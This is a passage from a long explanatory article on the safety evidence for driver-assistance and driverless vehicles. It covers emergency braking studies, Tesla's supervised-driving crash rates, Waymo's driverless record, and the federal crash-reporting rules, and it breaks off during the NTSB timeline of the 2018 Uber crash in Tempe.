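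The RALPH program, described in Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler*, sampled the camera image to estimate how sharply the road was curving and how far the van was from the centre of its lane. It then combined the two estimates into a steering command. If the road bent left and the van was 20 cm too far right, for example, both estimates would make it steer left. RALPH could find the lane from painted markings, road edges, ruts, discoloured tracks or the position of the car ahead. It sometimes failed on fresh tarmac without markings, in low sun or in shadows, and then a researcher took the wheel.

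RALPH's 98% was still far from autonomy, because the remaining 50 miles were spread over the trip. At 60 mph, the researchers would have taken over about every half-hour if each takeover lasted half a mile (100 takeovers), or about every two hours if each lasted two miles (25 takeovers). In either case, the van would probably have left the road on the first day without them. The average American vehicle covers about 301,000 miles between police-reported crashes, so RALPH's failures would have had to become between about 2,600 and 10,600 times rarer to match that. RALPH also handled only steering, not speed or route choice.

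The same software was already useful as driver assistance. It could control a steering motor, but a computer could also compare its output with the driver's own steering and sound a warning if the vehicle was about to leave the road. In *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering*, Pomerleau and Jochem (1996) presented RALPH as a system that helps drivers steer, and they founded a company to sell the warning version for commercial vehicles. Where RALPH couldn't find the lane, the device could stay silent while the driver carried on steering, so the 50 miles that ruled out a driverless van would have made little difference to a user of the warning device.

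Twenty years later, the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi from San Francisco to New York. It drove itself for 99% of the 3,400 miles, mostly on highways, and people took over in tricky places such as roadworks (Durbin, 2015). The Audi had radar and lasers as well as cameras and did much more of the driving than RALPH had, yet the share of the trip on which people had to take over had fallen only from 1.8% to 1%. Pomerleau then thought that commercially available autonomous vehicles were still "probably five or 10 years" away.

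### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking measures the distance and closing speed to whatever is ahead, and brakes if a collision is imminent. If it fails to detect a stopped car, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, provided they haven't come to rely on it. Let *c* be the number of crashes that a group of drivers would have without the system, *s* the share it prevents and *f* the number it causes by braking for nothing. Then

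crashes with the system = (1 − *s*)*c* + *f*

The system is worth having whenever *sc* is greater than *f*, even if *s* is far below 1. For example, a braking system that prevents half of all rear-end crashes is very useful, whereas a driverless car that failed to brake for half of the stopped vehicles in its path would be unusable.

The actual share is close to half. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government, published *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* in 2025. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and the analysts matched these with police crash reports from 16 states.

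The analysts didn't know how far each car had been driven, so they used crashes in which a car was struck from behind as a substitute for mileage. Emergency braking should prevent a car from hitting the one in front, but it shouldn't affect how often other drivers run into it. In simplified form,

share prevented = 1 − (*A*₁/*B*₁) / (*A*₀/*B*₀)

where *A* counts the cars that struck another from behind, *B* counts those that were struck, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the system. If cars without it strike as often as they are struck, and cars with it strike 51 times for every 100 times they are struck, the system has prevented 49% of these crashes. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

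| Equipment | Type of crash | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Striking a vehicle from behind | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
| Lane-departure warning | Running off the road alone | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning and lane-keeping assistance | Running off the road alone | 5.3% | 9.2% |
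| Warning, lane-keeping assistance and lane centring | Running off the road alone | 4.4% | 10.6% |

The reduction in fatal and serious rear-end crashes was smaller, at 41.8%. Across all rear-end crashes, the reduction rose from 45.5% in cars from 2015–2017 to 51.6% in those from 2021–2023, so early versions were valuable well before engineers had finished improving them. When IIHS introduced a harder test at higher speeds in 2024, only three of the first ten small SUVs did well. By early 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles did, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025).

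The method would overstate the system's benefit if emergency braking made equipped cars more likely to be hit from behind, because *B*₁ would rise. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used mileage estimated from odometer readings instead. She found 49% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways among Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and collision warning than among those without. This result makes the PARTS figure more credible.

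The effect of pedestrian braking is much less settled. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, an earlier report from the same partnership, estimated a 9% reduction, which it described as its first statistically significant result for the feature. A 2022 IIHS study found a 27% reduction, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), and IIHS also noted that the systems worked less well at night. The two organisations used different data and definitions, so the true effect could be closer to either figure.

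Insurance claims also fell, though by less than rear-end crashes, since they cover many other kinds of damage. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, studied Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower with front emergency braking alone and 39% lower with the fullest set of features, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). Much of the additional benefit came from automatic braking in reverse, which prevents low-speed collisions in car parks. The largest sets were also fitted to newer cars with better versions of each feature, so the 39% isn't due only to having more features. An alert for tired or distracted drivers had no measurable additional benefit.

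False activations are the main drawback of automatic emergency braking. NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, and had 475 reports, including three crashes and eight injuries, when it opened the second stage of the inquiry. A separate investigation covered nearly 3 million Hondas, which had drawn 1,294 complaints by April 2024, according to AP News' *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024).

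At the average American rate, 295,125 cars that each cover 12,000 miles a year would be in about 11,800 police-reported crashes annually. If only 5% of these involved the car striking another from behind, preventing half of those would avoid nearly 300 crashes a year, compared with three reported crashes from false braking over several years. Even if owners reported only one in ten of the crashes from false braking, *sc* would still be far larger than *f*. Designers can also reduce *f* by making the system brake only when a collision is almost certain, accepting that it will sometimes fail to act.

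### Assistance on motorways

Lane centring and adaptive cruise control take over work from the driver, so they have to perform well almost continuously. Motorways make this easier because they have clear lanes, no crossing traffic and few pedestrians. In 2021, American interstates carried 26% of all miles driven but had only 10% of crashes, according to Cicchino. A mile on other roads was therefore about three times as likely to involve a crash.

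*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system that normally only keeps its lane and follows the car ahead. When it had to follow complete routes in 433 simulated scenes, it scored zero in 247, or 57%, because it caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the route. The result illustrates how much of driving an assistant can leave out and still be useful. It isn't a criticism of openpilot, which wasn't designed to follow complete routes and couldn't take a route as input.

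Retraining on the network's own driving reduced the number of zero scores to about 35, but the researchers still used openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead, with hand-written rules, to limit the car's speed. When they removed that limit, the number of zero scores rose to 103, of which 76 involved frontal collisions. Following another vehicle, a skill developed for a narrow product, therefore remained essential in a much wider task.

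General Motors uses satellite positioning to limit Super Cruise, its hands-free motorway assistant, to particular roads. Cicchino cites a study of owners' driving data in which people who used Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on eligible roads. But 28% of the cars with Super Cruise were never driven with it on, and nearly half of the rest had it on for less than a tenth of their eligible miles. The same study found less hard braking with Super Cruise than in manual driving under similar conditions, which is encouraging but isn't a measurement of crashes.

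Mercedes went further with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that the driver needn't watch, but only by severely narrowing the conditions in which it works. The American version works only in slow motorway traffic, at up to 40 mph, while German regulators have approved a version for speeds up to 95 km/h. In the United States, Drive Pilot was the only consumer system above Level 2, and the authorities allowed it only on certain roads in California and Nevada, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Slow traffic gives the driver more time to respond, and if the driver doesn't, stopping in the lane is less dangerous in a traffic jam than among vehicles travelling at 70 mph.

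### Convenience without a measurable safety gain

So far, there is little evidence that cars that steer and brake continuously are safer than cars that intervene only in emergencies. HLDI's 2021 study of Nissan Rogues found 8% fewer property-damage claims with emergency braking and collision warning, and no further reduction with adaptive cruise control or with ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centring. HLDI had been more hopeful in an earlier bulletin, suggesting that lane centring might get people to use cruise control more.

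Among BMWs and Minis, property-damage claims were 13% lower with emergency braking and 25% lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control, but adding lane centring did not reduce claims significantly further. The extra reduction with cruise control may have come from better emergency braking, because Cicchino found that BMWs with cruise control also had a better braking system that used a camera as well as radar.

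Insurance claims cover every type of road and many minor collisions, so a benefit limited to motorways might not show up in them. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states to examine rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways only. ProPILOT Assist initially looked effective. Rogues with it were in 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with only emergency braking, and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with only lane-departure warning and prevention.

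She then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use such systems and the lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The reductions were larger there, at 43% for rear-end crashes and 31% for lane departures, although they should have shrunk or disappeared if ProPILOT Assist had caused them. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain much of the difference. Headlights are one possible explanation, because the gap in lane-departure crashes on motorways was wider after dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, according to IIHS (2024).

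BMWs with lane centring had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than those with only lane-departure warning and prevention, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the PARTS results, adding lane centring to the other lane features also made no clear difference. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

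This evidence doesn't prove that partial automation has no effect. All these studies compare cars that have a system with cars that don't, without knowing whether the system was on at the time of a crash. If drivers used lane centring for 15% of their motorway miles, and it prevented a third of lane-departure crashes while it was on, the total number of those crashes on motorways would fall by only 5%. Cicchino's result for BMW is compatible with anything from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more, so it is too imprecise to detect a benefit or harm of that size. The cars were also early models, built between 2013 and 2019.

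A stronger reason to expect little safety benefit from motorway assistants is that only 6% of police-reported American crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. A perfect assistant that drivers used half the time could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. Cicchino adds that the two systems often share sensors, so both may well miss the same obstacle. Emergency braking is also on nearly all the time, on every kind of road, and usually supports someone who is actively driving, whereas an assistant that steers may lead the driver to pay less attention.

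Partial automation is still convenient, and drivers may value it on long journeys even if it prevents no crashes. Carmakers offered it on more than half of new models in 2023. But a convenience product can succeed at roughly the level RALPH reached in 1995, handling most miles comfortably and leaving the rest to the driver. The popularity of partial automation is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and even weaker evidence that it could drive without supervision.

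### Mines and freight routes

A company that controls the place where its vehicles drive can remove the human entirely without building a system that can drive anywhere. Komatsu put driverless haul trucks to work at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, about 12 years before the public could ride in a driverless taxi in Phoenix. Large iron-ore mines in Western Australia later adopted similar trucks.

Driverless mining trucks carry rock back and forth along mapped private roads. The mine keeps the public out and can fit its other vehicles with transmitters that report their positions, so the trucks don't have to recognise every road user from a camera image. If something unexpected blocks the road, a truck can stop and wait for a worker to deal with it, though the mine loses some production. The trucks succeeded mainly because of precise positioning and strict site rules, so their success is weak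 evidence about how well learned driving works on public roads.

Motorway freight is an intermediate case. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, and reported more than 100,000 driverless miles by that October. For some of that time, an observer sat in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request but didn't drive. A fixed route lets developers test the same ramps and junctions thousands of times, and they can postpone trips in bad weather. But 100,000 miles is far too few to show how safe the trucks were.

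A freight company also can't keep other people off the motorway, and stopping there is harder than in a mine. A truck travelling at 65 mph needs about 105 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and it may then be standing beside fast traffic. Truck drivers have to put out warning devices when they stop on the road, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. Aurora asked for an exemption, which trucking groups opposed, according to Land Line.

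### Conditions that favoured early use

| Function | Variety it must handle | If it does nothing or stops | Main customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning | Lane edges | The driver keeps steering | Truck operators, later car buyers |
| Emergency braking | Obstacles ahead | The driver keeps driving | Car buyers |
| Lane centring and cruise control | Motorway lanes and the car ahead | The driver must notice and take over | Car buyers who want less effort |
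| Drive Pilot | Slow motorway traffic | The car asks the driver to take over, or stops among slow vehicles | Luxury-car buyers |
| Mine trucks | One private site | The truck waits on a private road | Mining companies |
| Motorway freight | A few public routes | The truck stops beside fast traffic | Freight companies |

Each function faced limited variety and had a customer who would pay for that particular task. When an early system could not handle a situation, either it could do nothing because a person was still driving, or the vehicle could stop without putting anyone in much danger. Motorway freight has neither advantage in full, which may partly explain why driverless trucks have grown more slowly than driverless taxis. City taxis face far more variety, but they mostly travel slowly enough to stop with less risk.

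Such conditions are easy to find in hindsight, and six cases are too few to test them properly. They also predict whether a product will be useful to someone, not whether it will prevent crashes. Lane-departure warning, which came out of the 1995 drive, met all the conditions, yet PARTS found no significant reduction in crashes among cars that had the warning but no steering assistance.

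## Crash records with and without a human supervisor

PARTS could measure the effect of emergency braking because people were driving nearly all the cars, with and without the feature. Crash records are harder to interpret for systems that do most or all of the driving. Tesla publishes crash rates for cars whose drivers supervise the software, and Waymo publishes them for cars with nobody at the wheel. Both report crash rates far below those of human drivers, but they count different kinds of crashes on different roads and compare themselves with different groups of drivers.

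### What makes two crash rates comparable

A crash rate depends on much more than driving skill. The examples below come from Waymo's safety page and Tesla's application for European approval. The rows cover different kinds of crash, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| What differs | The two groups | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Human-driven Teslas on motorways and on local streets | 0.21 and 1.00 |
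| Place | Human drivers in Phoenix and in San Francisco | 1.95 and 6.71 |
| Vehicle | Human-driven Teslas on motorways, with and without features such as emergency braking | 0.21 and 0.64 |
| Unit | American police-reported crashes in 2022, and the vehicles involved in them | 1.9 and 3.3 |

The last row matters because a robotaxi operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so human crashes have to be counted by vehicle too. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, counting each crash once. A robotaxi fleet would look about 1.8 times as bad as it really was when compared with such a baseline.

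Robotaxi operators have had to report even light contact, which human drivers rarely report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, each side's speed changed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone go unreported to the police. It is therefore fairer to compare only crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag than to compare all crashes.

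### The federal crash reports

Most public information about these crashes in the United States comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies when the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

| | Level 2 systems | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | The same, and any crash after which a vehicle needs towing |
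| Report monthly | Nothing further | Property damage likely to exceed $1,000, and some smaller crashes |

Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. The $1,000 threshold is also new, so a fleet's count of minor crashes could have fallen after June 2025 even if its driving did not improve.

A company that doesn't report faces fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, but companies can report only the crashes they know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers may never hear of a crash in a privately owned car unless the car transmits data or the owner contacts them. A carmaker whose cars transmit more data may therefore report more Level 2 crashes than a competitor whose system is no safer.

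The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. Without the written account, an outsider often can't tell whether the car hit something or was hit.

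### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's European application covers North American driving from January to October 2025, when customers drove 1.91 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and had 382 "major" collisions, or one every 5 million miles. A collision is major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. Tesla attributes a collision to the system if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over just before it.

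Tesla compares these drivers with people driving Teslas by hand, in cars that have emergency braking and similar features.

| Road | Major collisions with the system | Rate per million miles | Rate for human-driven Teslas | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34–54%) |
| Main roads | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55–78%) |
| Town streets | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41–57%) |
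| Local streets | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21–55%) |

Tesla makes a much larger claim in its publicity. The Verge reports that the company advertised 5.1 million miles between major collisions with the system on. Tesla's February 2026 estimate for the average American driver was one every 660,000 miles, according to *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, on the enthusiast site Drive Tesla Canada. The first figure is almost eight times the second.

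The driving software doesn't account for most of that gap. According to the same February figures, human-driven Teslas with active safety features went about 2.2 million miles between major collisions, more than three times Tesla's figure for the average American driver. Teslas using the driving software went about 2.3 times as far as those human-driven Teslas.

Part of the remaining difference comes from the choice of roads. Motorways made up 63% of the miles driven with the system, compared with 46% of the miles driven by hand. If human-driven Teslas had covered the same 1.91 billion miles on the same mix of roads, they would have had about 752 major collisions. The cars using the system had 382, which is 49% fewer, so Tesla's own data support a reduction by a factor of about two.

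### What could explain the remaining half

Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, which could greatly affect the comparison. Suppose that people driving by hand on town streets have 0.4 major collisions per million miles in easy conditions and 1.2 in hard ones, and do half their miles in each. Their overall rate is 0.8. If 90% of their miles with the system on are in easy conditions, and it has no effect on safety, their rate with it on is 0.48, so it would seem to prevent 40% of collisions.

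The two groups may also differ in their cars and owners. Tesla limited the group using the system to cars with its newer computer, Hardware 4, but defined the human-driven group by the cars' safety features. People who pay for the system or choose to use it may be more or less careful than other Tesla owners.

Another comparison in the application shows how much drivers and places matter. Europeans driving Teslas by hand had 38 to 45% fewer major collisions per mile than North Americans doing the same, depending on the type of road. That gap is nearly as large as the one Tesla attributes to its software. North Americans using the system did no better on motorways than Europeans driving by hand, and the 4% difference on local streets could easily be due to chance. They did better on main roads, by 43%, and on town streets, by 16%.

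Tesla's definition of a collision also leaves out much of the harm cars do to people outside them. To count as a minor collision, a crash must change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a two-tonne car travelling at 50 km/h hits an 80 kg pedestrian and carries them along, it slows by only about 2 km/h. Unless a restraint deployed, Tesla would count this crash in neither of its categories, even if the pedestrian died.

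As further evidence of safer driving, Tesla reports that emergency braking activated 73 to 84% less often with the system on. Drivers' choices about when to use the system complicate this comparison too, and a supervisor may intervene before emergency braking activates. Tesla's staff also drove the system for more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributed to its performance. Human-driven Teslas in Europe would average only about 0.2 major collisions over that distance, so this record is weak evidence that the system is safer.

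On town streets, the rate of major collisions with the system in use fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for human-driven Teslas hardly changed. Better software is a likely reason, but the system's mileage on those streets also grew fivefold, so the mix of drivers and trips probably changed too.

### Outside checks on Tesla's numbers

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months auditing the collision data with Tesla. The audit checked whether the system had been on, removed duplicates and compared the collisions with the cars' records. It makes simple miscounting less likely, but it doesn't correct for drivers choosing when to use the system.

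Independent critics have focused on the comparison with the average American. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman examined a November 2025 report in which Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions. He pointed out that Tesla had compared its cars with vehicles that are on average more than 12 years old, and called the result "marketing puffery". Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, told The Verge that he put "very little faith" in the numbers because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions, which is a judgement about the company rather than an analysis of the data. Neither critic had the crash-by-crash records needed to calculate a corrected figure.

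Tesla's American average also probably makes the average driver look worse by using tow-away crashes as a substitute for airbag crashes, since many tow-away crashes set off no airbag. Tesla divides the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. This works out at about 1.5 major collisions per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark for airbag deployments in a driver's own vehicle is lower, at 1.06 per million miles, even though it covers only city streets, where crashes are more common than on motorways.

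The reduction in crashes, whatever its true size, is for a car and a driver together. In its application, Tesla attributes part of the safety result to the driver's ability to take over and to the system that monitors the driver's attention.

### Waymo's record without a supervisor

Researchers at Waymo have compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in a series of papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Over 7.1 million miles, the cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The next study covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo's summary of the study reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

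Waymo updates the same comparison on its safety page. At about 170 million miles, it reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any injury than the human benchmark. The latest total is 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, so the "200+ million" in its August publication was rounded down. The confidence intervals below are calculated from Waymo's rounded counts and treat the human benchmark as exact.

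| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
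| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Almost half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, the type that fell least, probably because other drivers run into Waymo's cars, which a car can do little to prevent. The table doesn't show which vehicle struck the other, but the Waymo car's own airbags went off in only about 13 of the 80 airbag crashes, as one would expect if the front of another vehicle usually took the impact.

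### How far the human benchmark can be trusted

Waymo builds the benchmark from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties it serves, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the number of human injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported. Each of these choices raises or lowers the apparent benefit, so the comparison is worth repeating with different ones.

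Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Using the whole country as the benchmark, including its quiet rural roads and motorways, is a much harsher test. NHTSA's national counts imply about 1.4 injury crashes per million vehicle miles after the same correction, compared with 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark and 0.67 for Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars would still have about half as many injury crashes per mile as the national benchmark. The size of the reduction therefore depends on the benchmark, but there seems to be a reduction under any plausible choice.

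Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The published reduction in crashes therefore doesn't prove that the cars drive better than a sober person who is paying attention.

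The comparison also covers only the five areas where Waymo has driven most, although it served 14 cities by September 2026. Waymo (2025) left out Atlanta because of its low mileage. When the company later included Atlanta, its cars had been in no crashes with serious injuries there, while human drivers would have been in about 1.2 over the same distance, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have had no such crashes 30% of the time.

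### Who has checked Waymo's results

Waymo employees wrote the studies and run the safety page, so outside verification matters. The crashes come from federal reports, and anyone can download the list of crashes Waymo included. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing or was legally parked, because police records also omit human-driven vehicles in those situations. To identify serious injuries, the company relies on police reports it requests from the authorities, and it labels a case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. The list has only three serious-injury crashes, so two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

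Outsiders have to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, but a moderate error in them would barely change the result. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. If a fleet's intersection crashes fall by more than its crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the total. In Waymo's figures, intersections account for 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used federal reports from every company with driverless cars between 2021 and 2024, and its results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This supports the pattern, but the mix of crashes doesn't show whether a fleet has too many of them.

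Waymo also quotes David Zuby, chief research officer at IIHS, who praised its openness and hoped other companies would follow. His praise is for publishing the data and does not confirm the results.

A driving system with a good average crash record can still have serious faults. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in April 2026 after some drove onto flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

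### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims instead, setting those against Waymo beside those against human drivers from the same postcodes. In a liability claim, someone else demands payment for damage or injury. These claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they leave out many crashes in which another driver ran into a Waymo.

An early study of Waymo's cars covered 3.8 million miles, and a later one covered 25.3 million. In the later study, the cars drew nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have drawn about 78 and 26 over the same distance. These are reductions of 88% for property damage and 92% for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Because the cars drew so few claims, the estimates are imprecise,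 and a simple 95% interval for the reduction in injury claims runs from 72% to 99%.

Swiss Re and Waymo also compared Waymo's cars with the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, and the reductions in claims were only slightly different, at 86 and 90%. Older cars in the human benchmark therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage, whereas vehicle age explains much of the difference between Tesla's record and the average American's. The study is a valuable check because Swiss Re's data on human drivers come from outside Waymo, but it was a joint project and Waymo says it is still in peer review.

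### Why the death rate remains uncertain

Waymo's safety page combines deaths and serious injuries in one category, and deaths are too rare to analyse separately with confidence. At the national rate of one fatal crash per 59 million vehicle miles, human drivers would be involved in about 4.6 fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have no fatal crashes about 1% of the time and two or fewer about 16% of the time. One or two fatal crashes, even if other drivers caused them, can therefore turn strong evidence that a fleet is safer than average into weak evidence. The national average is also a poor match for city streets, where speeds are lower but there are more pedestrians.

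At the same national rate, Tesla's 1.91 billion supervised miles would involve about 32 fatal crashes, enough for a useful comparison. But Tesla defines its two crash categories by which restraints deploy and how much the car's speed changes, not by injuries or deaths. A count of deaths would also need a benchmark with similar cars and roads, or it would have the same problems as the sevenfold claim.

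### Tesla's robotaxis in the federal data

Tesla's robotaxis run a version of its software without a responsible driver, so they could in principle connect the crash records with and without a supervisor. The early rides don't, because they had a monitor in the passenger seat. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that staff also watched the cars remotely and could step in. They describe the early performance as strong, but any crash that a monitor or remote operator prevented would not appear in the record.

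NHTSA's order treats a robotaxi as an automated driving system whether or not a safety operator is on board, so crashes with and without an operator are reported in the same category. An analyst has to separate them and then find the mileage for each. If a fleet reports six crashes in total, over one million miles with operators and one million without, the rate without operators could be anything from zero to six per million miles until each crash is matched to a type of trip. If the company has had the written accounts of the crashes withheld, it is also hard to tell how many of the six its software caused.

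The number of robotaxi reports also isn't comparable with the number for customers' cars. Federal rules require a report when a robotaxi scrapes a bollard and does $1,500 of damage, but not when a customer's supervised Tesla does the same.

Tesla announced its millionth mile without a monitor in September 2026. Over a million miles on the streets that Waymo's cars use in Austin, human drivers would average about 2.3 crashes with an airbag deployment and 0.17 with a serious injury. At those rates, they would have a 10% chance of having no airbag crashes over that distance and an 84% chance of having no serious-injury crashes. Even with no crashes of either kind, a million miles is therefore too short a record to show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

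The order covers only American roads, so it provides no comparable data on Apollo Go, Pony.ai or WeRide in China. Their published fleet sizes and ride numbers can't be converted into crash rates.

### Why one arrangement can't stand in for the other

Tesla's supervised cars have a major collision about every 5 million miles. The same software could have very different crash rates without a supervisor, depending on how many of its dangerous errors drivers now catch. If drivers miss 1% of these errors, the software alone would have a major collision every 50,000 miles, about 40 times as often as a human-driven Tesla. If they miss half, it would have one every 2.5 million miles, slightly less often than a human-driven Tesla.

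Waymo's crash rate already includes crashes from errors that no driver was there to correct, so it is direct evidence of how its driverless service, with help from remote staff, performs in the places it serves. Adding a supervisor wouldn't necessarily make the cars safer, because a supervisor can't stop another driver from hitting the car from behind and may cause some crashes. Private owners would also take the car onto roads and into weather that Waymo avoids.

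Away from motorways, Tesla's supervised cars had 0.34 major collisions per million miles, while Waymo's cars set off their own airbags 0.05 times per million miles. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Tesla also counts collisions that set off other restraints, and its customers drive across a whole continent in cars they maintain themselves. The gap is too large to ignore, but the figures don't separate the effects of the software, the sensors, the roads and the people.

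| Record | Driverless or supervised | Distance | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's 2025 figures | Supervised | 1.91 billion miles | Car and driver together have about half as many major collisions as human-driven Teslas on similar types of road | Whether the software is the cause, or how it would do alone |
| Waymo's safety page | Driverless | 271.3 million miles | Far fewer injury crashes than the average driver in five areas | The death rate, or performance on motorways and in new cities |
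| Swiss Re and Waymo | Driverless | 25.3 million miles | Far fewer liability claims, even compared with the newest human-driven cars | The rate of deaths or serious injuries |
| *Where ADS Crashes Differ* | Driverless | Not needed | Which types of crash are unusually common or rare | How often crashes happen |
| Federal reports on Tesla's robotaxis | Both, under one heading | About 1 million miles without a monitor by September 2026 | That particular crashes happened | Whether the cars are safer than human drivers |

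## Investigations of individual failures

Investigations can show how a particular car came to hit someone or drive into a flood, which crash totals cannot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American federal agency, reconstructs a few serious accidents and publishes a probable cause for each. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects that a whole line of vehicles may share. When NHTSA or the manufacturer finds one, the manufacturer recalls the vehicles and describes the defect in a public filing. For driving software, a recall usually means installing an update. Lawsuits occasionally make further details public.

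An individual case shows only that a certain failure can happen, and sometimes why, but not how often. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) with 58 reports of traffic violations. Tesla's customers drove 1.91 billion miles with the system in the first ten months of that year. That works out to one report every 33 million miles, which is not a meaningful estimate of how often FSD breaks traffic laws, because few owners write to a regulator about a red light, and many will have braked before the car could run it.

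### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, with a test driver at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB published an unusually complete timeline of the crash in 2019.

| Time before impact | What the software did |
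|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected an object by radar and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds | Changed the classification to "bicycle" |
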